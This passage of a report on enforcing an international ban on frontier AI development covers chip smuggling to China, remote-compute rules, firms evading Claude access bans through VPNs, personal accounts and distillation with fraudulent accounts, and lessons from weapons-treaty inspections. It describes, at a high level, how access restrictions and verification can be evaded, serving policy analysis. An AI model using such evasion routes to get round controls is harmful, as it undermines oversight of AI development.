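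The two methods gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Several of the same brokers appear in both, and some of the chips on sale in China probably came from the Supermicro scheme. The group combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each. It acknowledges that averaging the draws raised the median and narrowed the range. Because the group gave more weight to the diversion estimate, a weighted average of the two medians would have been below 615,000, but the combined median was 660,000. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

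Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 452,000 |
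| April 2026 estimate | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ by about a quarter in the number of chips but by almost half in computing power. The later estimate assumes that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newest chips, which are several times as fast as the older ones. Both the Supermicro indictment and reporting from China support that assumption. The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figures and the April estimate also took much of its dealer model from the think tank.

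### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without smuggling it by renting time on one in Malaysia or Japan, sending its data over the internet and downloading the trained model. The Information reported that Google, Microsoft and many smaller cloud companies offered Chinese firms Nvidia chips this way. The practice was generally legal before November 2026, and none of the smuggling estimates include it.

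The Diffusion Rule might have limited these rentals. After the government decided not to enforce it, data centres multiplied in Singapore and other places where Chinese companies could rent. Eighteen months passed before a replacement took effect.

The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several sites that work as one.

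Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the government will presume the exporter knew it was serving China. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that officials also maintain some earlier rentals were already illegal, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers the claims about past rentals contestable.

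The limit may be low enough to hinder a leading Chinese developer, but it is far too high for a production ban. At the speed assumed earlier for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, 760 H100s would reach that draft's strict limit of 10^24 operations in about two weeks.

Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because they stay in a known building and the operator can cut off a customer the same day. A production ban would also avoid much of the problem of forbidden buyers renting chips, because it would apply to the data centre whoever the customer was, as long as the host country had joined the ban.

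### Did the controls work?

There is a strong case that the export controls failed. If the central estimate is right, smugglers supplied about half as much computing power as China obtained by every other means. Dealers sold the chips openly. Measured by computing power, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because officials had tightened the rules. When they restricted the H20 in April 2025, buyers turned to the black market, and the *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in about three months. European carmakers had similarly responded to stricter emissions limits by evading them.

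Export controls can reduce supply even when many chips are smuggled past them. By Epoch AI's figures, China ended 2025 with less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, including smuggled chips. Licence applications suggest that its companies wanted much more. They sought 3.4 million chips in about six months, seven times the median estimate of the number smuggled in two years. Some of those applications were probably inflated, because buyers who expect only partial approval have reason to ask for more than they need. But even a fifth of the number requested would exceed the median smuggling estimate.

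The evidence that smuggling raised costs is more mixed. Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but one broker sold an order that cost $180 million for $230 million, a markup of less than 30%. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely during a severe shortage. Buyers also face problems other than price. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, and a company that depends on smugglers can't be sure of getting the next 10,000 chips when it needs them.

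The controls probably slowed the growth of China's computing power without stopping its best-funded companies from getting the chips they needed for any particular project. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models trained entirely in China by 2025 on known hardware, and only two of them used Chinese chips. Most developers evidently still depended on foreign chips and were still getting them, though some had bought theirs legally.

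A joint ban that included China would have a large advantage over the American controls, because Chinese police and customs officers could act against dealers in smuggled American chips. China's government has had no reason to stop companies from importing these chips, and a dealer in Shenzhen breaks no local law by selling them. Smugglers would also find it harder to buy chips if every country required owners of more than a few to keep them in monitored buildings.

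A ban on AI production would need much stricter chip controls than current US export controls, because it fails if one developer gathers enough chips for a single forbidden training run. The US controls partly succeed if China has half as many chips as it would otherwise have had. One Chinese dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, 300 could reach the draft agreement's strict limit in less than six weeks. Any agreement would also start with several hundred thousand smuggled chips already in China, whose owners have good reason not to declare them.

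## How firms keep using AI models they are barred from

A company can use an advanced AI model without owning any chips by opening an account with a supplier that runs the model on its own chips. The supplier then has to work out who its customers are and whom they work for. Anthropic has tried since 2025 to keep companies under Chinese control from using its Claude models, and in 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for everyone in the country. In both cases, some people got around the restrictions. The US government had more success in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most advanced models and the company switched them off for everyone.

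### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms of service forbid people to use Claude in China, Russia and several other countries. Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any business more than half owned by companies from those countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such businesses to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive expected the change to reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

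Claude remained popular in China. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found none who used Chinese coding tools. They used American ones and mentioned Claude most often. *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, quotes her account. Developers who used American tools were evidently not hard to find, though Wang warned that her sample was probably biased.

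In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. The co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that week, though he didn't know whether the new checks were the reason. By the end of the weekend he had switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it did not ask for ID, according to The Information. Many Russians made the same switch after Anthropic closed a large number of accounts in October, according to Inc. Russia (2026). As with the New York garages that passed dirty cars, a supplier that checks less carefully can win customers from a stricter one. Anthropic's checks may therefore have moved some forbidden use to OpenAI rather than ending it.

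ID checks also can't show whether someone works for a company barred by the ownership rule, because a passport doesn't name their employer. Anthropic can also ask organisations for their registration numbers, but both checks apply to only "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The results seem to have been uneven, with some users losing their accounts after showing a Chinese passport while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

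Anthropic's prospectus gives the best indication of how much forbidden use there was. Customers the company later found to have broken its rules supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*. The figure covers every kind of violation in every country, so the Chinese share is unknown, and it leaves out customers Anthropic didn't catch. Like Nvidia, Anthropic earns money from forbidden customers until it notices them, but it has a stronger reason to look because some of them may be using Claude to build a rival.

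### Leaving the violation to employees

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported how two large Chinese companies kept using Claude. Ant, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave staff corporate accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not provide access itself, but it had started letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The engineers connected through VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country.

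These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), so the usual punishment is losing an account. Under ByteDance's arrangement, the account belongs to the engineer, and the company gets the code the engineer writes with Claude. If Anthropic closes the account, the company loses a subscription that costs at most a few hundred dollars a month.

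Having engineers use personal accounts also protects the company from losing all its access at once. Suppose 1,000 engineers use Claude and Anthropic has a one-in-ten chance each month of finding any given account. If they all share a corporate account, there is a one-in-ten chance each month that all 1,000 lose access together. If each has a personal account, the average loss is the same, but about 100 lose access each month while the other 900 keep working. This protection fails if Anthropic finds something that links many accounts, as may have happened in October, when users in Russia, Hong Kong and mainland China lost access at about the same time.

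Managers can let employees find their own way around a ban instead of setting up a scheme. A poster using the name Morgan on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, whose post Ding translates, described the big technology companies' attitude to Claude Code as "secretly use it". According to Morgan, the companies could not buy it officially, so they left employees to get access themselves and either ignored it or paid the bill. Ding thought Morgan seemed to have inside knowledge of the industry, and the description matches what the ByteDance employees told the newspaper.

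A government could act against this arrangement more effectively than a supplier can. An investigator with a warrant could read ByteDance's financial records, which Anthropic can't, and would find the expense claims. A law could hold an employer responsible for forbidden tools that it pays for. If the employer paid nothing and didn't ask which tools its staff used, investigators would have a much harder job.

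Anthropic has tried to close some of these routes. Since 12 November 2026 its policy has stated that the bar applies to employees of Chinese-controlled companies even when they work in a permitted country, and covers access to Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) points out that this clarifies the existing bar. Ant's arrangement was already against the rules, so the main obstacle to stopping it was finding it.

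A firm would find it much harder to leave a large training run to employees, because nobody can carry one out with a personal subscription. But a company can use many small accounts to copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic told US senators in June that people connected to Alibaba's AI lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary.

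In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded, and the figures come from Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, closing the accounts came too late to undo much of the damage, because a developer that saved the answers can keep training on them.

### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

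Alibaba then banned Claude Code itself. On 30 June 2026, a Reddit user revealed that the tool had contained hidden code since early April. The code checked the user's time zone and network settings against lists that included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When it found a match, it covertly marked the tool's messages to Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar called the code an experiment to prevent account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had replaced it.

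Alibaba called the code a "backdoor" risk and listed Claude Code as high-risk software. From 10 July, employees had to uninstall Anthropic's products and use Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant, an insider told Caixin (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). The worry was reasonable, because a programming tool can read a company's source code and this one had been secretly reporting on its users. But Alibaba also had a product to promote, and Anthropic had accused it of distillation a few weeks earlier. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) notes that no independent security firm had published a full audit of the code.

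So for a time both Anthropic and Alibaba barred Alibaba's staff from using the same tool. Alibaba was in a much better position to enforce its rule because it owned the computers and could check what was installed on them, while Anthropic had to guess from time zones and network settings where its customers worked. A government that wants to stop firms from using a forbidden model may do better to give employers a reason to police their staff than to rely on suppliers alone.

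Even employers struggle to keep staff from using a forbidden tool when it is better than the alternative. Alibaba employees told a commenter on Ding's article that the company had earlier let them run Claude on an internal cloud platform that kept it off their computers. They used Claude Code on their work computers anyway, because it was more convenient and better than what they got in Qoder. This account is secondhand and mostly describes behaviour before the ban, but it suggests that a lawful alternative won't be enough if people find it awkward to use.

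Not all other Chinese technology companies copied Alibaba. A national database of software vulnerabilities warned users about Claude Code on 8 July, but said they could either remove the affected versions or upgrade to one without the hidden code. Qoder now has 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools, according to the research firm IDC. Ding suspects that this figure is based on asking companies which tools they have adopted, which would miss engineers who use Claude instead.

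Employees elsewhere break their employers' AI rules too. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. The question covered any breach, such as putting confidential information into a public chatbot, so we can't tell how many used a tool that their employer had banned outright. People may be reluctant to admit to breaking rules, which would make the true share of rule-breakers higher.

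### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for everyone in the country because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

The order was aimed at OpenAI, so Italians who got around it had little to fear. Outsiders could not count them directly, so David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used indirect evidence. They measured programmers' activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and how many Italians looked for tools to get past the block.

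Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared developers in Italy with others in Austria and France before and after the block. If activity changed only in Italy, the block was the likely cause. The first version of the study became well known for finding that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered.

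The 50% drop applies to only one kind of output, the release of a finished version of a program for others to install. Before and after the block, a developer who belonged to a company or other organisation made a release on about 2.4% of days. The block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample had roughly 960 such developers, so two normal days would include about 46 cases of a developer making a release. The drop therefore amounts to about 23 fewer cases. The study found no significant change in three broader measures of these developers' activity, or in any activity it measured among developers without an organisation.

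Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers' output fell because they spent time getting around the block, and recovered once they succeeded. The timing is consistent with this, but the data don't show whether any particular developer used a VPN.

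Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that version with a larger study that reached a different conclusion:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | over 8,000 | over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Main measures | releases | any productive activity, problems resolved, proposed changes accepted |
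| Period after the block | two working days, then three more | four working days |
| Overall output | releases down about 50%, then normal | no significant change |

The change came mainly because the economists stopped relying on releases and instead measured whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, which happens about ten times as often and is less sensitive to a few chance events. They also divided developers by experience, using the age of their GitHub accounts, whereas the first version had emphasised whether they belonged to an organisation.

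Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%. The measure of how many of their proposed changes other programmers accepted rose by almost half, though from a low level. Experienced developers' overall output did not change significantly, but they resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects. These results partly agree with the first version, where the drop in releases was clearest among people with older accounts.

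ChatGPT may have held beginners back because its code was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which 52% of its answers to programming questions contained errors, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Their benefit from losing access shrank after a couple of days.

The result is probably a poor guide to what a firm would lose today, because coding models have improved greatly since 2023. It is better evidence of people's willingness to get around a block. Italians rushed to look for VPNs even though losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output only slightly on average, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, was still available. The block may have been more effective inside companies, many of which don't allow VPNs or Tor on their computers.

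Investors seem to have expected a larger effect. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less during the block than shares in less exposed ones. A gap that large is hard to explain by a one-month block on a single chatbot that people could still reach through a VPN. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI more widely or for longer, or the exposed companies may have had other bad news that month.

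### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order also covered foreign citizens inside the country, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

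This order was easy to enforce because the models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Customers only sent questions and received answers, so nobody had to track them down or confiscate anything. Any customer could also have noticed if the models were still running. Under the earlier test, the chance of punishment for disobeying was close to 100%, and Anthropic had a great deal to lose because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It went further than the order required, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

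So the company that struggled for a year to exclude Chinese-controlled firms could exclude everyone almost immediately. Switching a model off is much easier than deciding who may use it. As with rented chips, this favours a production ban, which needs no list of forbidden customers.

There is less evidence about what customers used while the models were gone. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were all Chinese in the week the order came out. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there, so the order can't explain their lead. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas rose more than 30% on the next trading day, though the company had also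 just released a new version of its model.

Most of the other evidence is predictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese open-weight ones. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, also expected foreign customers to gradually leave. Price was another reason to switch, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Fable 5 cost $50. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and many customers may have preferred to wait or use one of Anthropic's older models. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors similar orders could follow, which would give customers more reason to keep an alternative ready.

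### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic's customers never had a copy of Fable 5, so Triolo's clients could lose access to it overnight. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, can run it without an account, and the developer cannot turn it off.

A government could still make such a model less convenient to use by ordering websites to delete the file and forbidding cloud companies to offer it. These measures might have a large effect on ordinary businesses, because the biggest models need expensive chips, which most firms would rather rent than buy. But officials would not know who already had a copy, and as with Brazil's smuggled soybeans, a few copies could supply everyone else. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, including to remove safeguards.

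How much this weakens a ban depends on how good the open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be wider for some abilities. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

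A firm may have reason to break the rules for the latest model even if it can lawfully run one only three months out of date. The Chinese developers Wang met in January were choosing American tools, and ByteDance was willing to pay for Claude although it makes its own coding assistant. Small differences in quality apparently matter a lot to people who use these tools all day, and they may matter even more to a company that believes its competitors have the better tool.

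A production ban would stop progress in closed models, but it would stop progress in open-weight models only if it covered their developers too. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued at their present pace, Raschka's estimate implies that anyone could download a model as good as the best American products within about three months. Even a ban that covered every developer could not withdraw the models that people had already downloaded. Each open-weight release before the ban would therefore raise the level of AI available after it, and developers who expected a ban might have a reason to release their models early.

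## What weapons treaties show about inspection and cheating

A ban on AI production would have to bind governments as well as firms. A government could hide a data centre more easily than a firm could, because it could have the police guard the site rather than investigate it. Governments have run secret weapons programmes in breach of treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The ways these programmes were discovered suggest what AI inspectors could expect to catch.

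| Treaty | What it bans | Who checks | Main violations | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each state, with its own sensors | Minor: radioactive dust from underground tests crossed borders | Other countries' sensors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Secret work in Iraq, North Korea and Iran | A lost war, laboratory samples, an exile group |
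| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Nobody | A very large Soviet programme | Defectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same for chemical weapons, and using them | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Syria's hidden stocks and its attacks | Victims and samples from the attacks |

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention covers 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

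The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then enlarged its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Estimates of the programme's staff at its peak range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000, partly because some count only Biopreparat and others add the military laboratories. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war had broken out.

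Other countries got a strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government didn't believe them, but some leading American scientists found the story plausible, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, the network's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

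Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would surely have made cheating harder, but they might not have proved it. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in the Soviet Union in January 1991, and thanks to the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, they knew what to look for. They left convinced that the Soviets had been making weapons, but their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and denied everything.

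### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each of its 193 members to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and to destroy its stocks while OPCW inspectors watch. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Members also declared 97 production facilities, most of which they have verifiably destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues.

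Those totals cover only what governments admitted they had. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could work freely only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

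Something similar may have happened in Russia. In September 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it.

The convention lets any member request a *challenge inspection* of another at short notice to search for undeclared weapons, and the accused state can't refuse, as Wasil and colleagues explain. But no member has ever used this power, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which relies on a 2021 source. One likely reason is that a government has to reveal some of its intelligence to justify the request, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement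 on AI also includes challenge inspections, but if governments are as reluctant to request them, they may deter less cheating than they seem to.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. The other members agree not to have them in return for help with nuclear power. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium actually there, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb.

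Iraq passed these audits throughout the 1980s. About twice a year, inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at plants it hadn't declared. The inspectors had no practical way to investigate this. Their job was only to confirm that declared material had stayed where it belonged.

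American intelligence also missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had come very close to a bomb by the time of the Gulf War, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

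In 1997 the agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. It made three important changes:

- States must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and can ask to see other places.
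- They can take samples at these places. A cloth wiped along a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after someone has removed the machines.

The agency now combines material accounting and inspections with remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Inspectors have used samples to catch governments lying. In 1992, samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In Iran, though, inspectors needed help knowing where to look. An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The following year, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in a workshop that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples.

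### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Sensors could detect explosions in the air from far away, but an underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how to carry them out.

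The United States and the Soviet Union ended up leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty had no inspectors and needed none, and both countries kept to it, apart from some radioactive dust that escaped from underground tests. But they carried out more tests after signing it than before.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither three nor seven was a scientific result. Seismologists could estimate how many suspicious tremors they would be unable to explain each year, but they couldn't tell a president how many of those to tolerate. Opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

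Doubts about verifying a nuclear test ban persisted even as instruments improved. Scientists from many countries spent two decades designing a monitoring system for a complete ban, and governments adopted much of their work in a new treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of those doubts. Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on training compute. Negotiators would have to decide the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could always object that inspectors might miss a slightly smaller run.

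### Why states keep inspectors out

A state may refuse inspections even if it has no banned weapons, because inspectors could also see things a rival could use against it. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, a deal lasts only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep to the deal.

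Suppose a state would gain 100 by secretly building a banned weapon and lose 50 if its rival caught it. Inspections then deter the state only if the chance of detection is above about 67%. Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the rival military secrets worth 1, and that the rival would break the deal to exploit them once they were worth more than 60. The state can't safely accept more than a 60% chance of detection, and the rival needs about 67%, so they can't agree. If a better instrument revealed half as many secrets for the same chance of detection, even certain detection would reveal secrets worth only 50, so any chance above about 67% would work.

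Iraq after the Gulf War is the clearest case of such a failure. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, and it could have proved this by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to him. That may be too confident, since some American officials wanted to remove him anyway.

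A country may also resist inspection to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material were low. If France had found out, it would have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in 1987, when they agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but accepted that risk.

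In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. This holds however tempting the weapon is, because a state whose rival could see all its cheating would do no better than in an open arms race. But the model treats weapons purely as an expense, so both sides save money by not building them. AI companies expect to earn a great deal, and a country that halted development would give up that income as well as the military advantage.

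AI may also make the conflict worse. Better AI would help inspectors find cheating, but it would also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking records, including records they collected years earlier. Daley describes a cycle in which a state limits what inspectors see because it fears spying, the missing data leaves more doubt, and critics at home use that doubt to demand more access.

### Giving up a weapon without a substitute

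Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that inspections are the main obstacle. They found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, the United States and China might not agree to stop developing AI even if inspections worked perfectly.

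Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that they accepted this because violations would not seriously threaten them. The major powers that signed had hydrogen bombs, and British analysts had judged that germ weapons would add only a "negligible" deterrent. The Soviet Union then violated the treaty on an enormous scale, despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. So a government that has a substitute for a weapon may be more willing to sign a ban on it, but may still not comply.

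The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the claim better. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs, and many of the countries that gave up the option of building them, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection instead. The 1963 test ban also fits, since governments that wanted to test weapons could still do so underground.

The Chemical Weapons Convention supports the claim in one sense, because the United States and Russia could do without nerve gas. They had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones, and troops in protective suits can survive a gas attack. But both countries destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of usable weapons in front of foreign inspectors, and opened commercial chemical plants to them. That counts against a related argument by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that great powers don't submit to invasive monitoring. The 1987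 missile treaty also counts against it, although both sides could hit the same targets with missiles based at sea.

None of the four treaties refutes the claim, but it is hard to imagine one that could. Almost any weapon has something that could pass for a substitute, and one is easy to find after a government has given the weapon up. Few technologies have been powerful enough to test the claim properly. It is still a good reason to expect difficulty with AI, because a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious replacement for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think limits would be hardest to agree once one country had a large lead, because its rivals could offer little of equal value in return.

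### Fear as a reason to stop

A government doesn't need a substitute for a technology it is afraid to use. Scher argues that superintelligence differs from a nuclear weapon in this respect, because a bomb gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the nuclear case as evidence that fear can produce restraint. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that states shared enough of that fear to accept IAEA inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. States had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control.

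This shows that fear helps, but not that it is enough. The governments with the most bombs asked other countries to accept the inspections and exempted their own weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated over underground tests within months of the missile crisis, when both had every reason to be afraid, but they couldn't agree on a number of inspections between three and seven.

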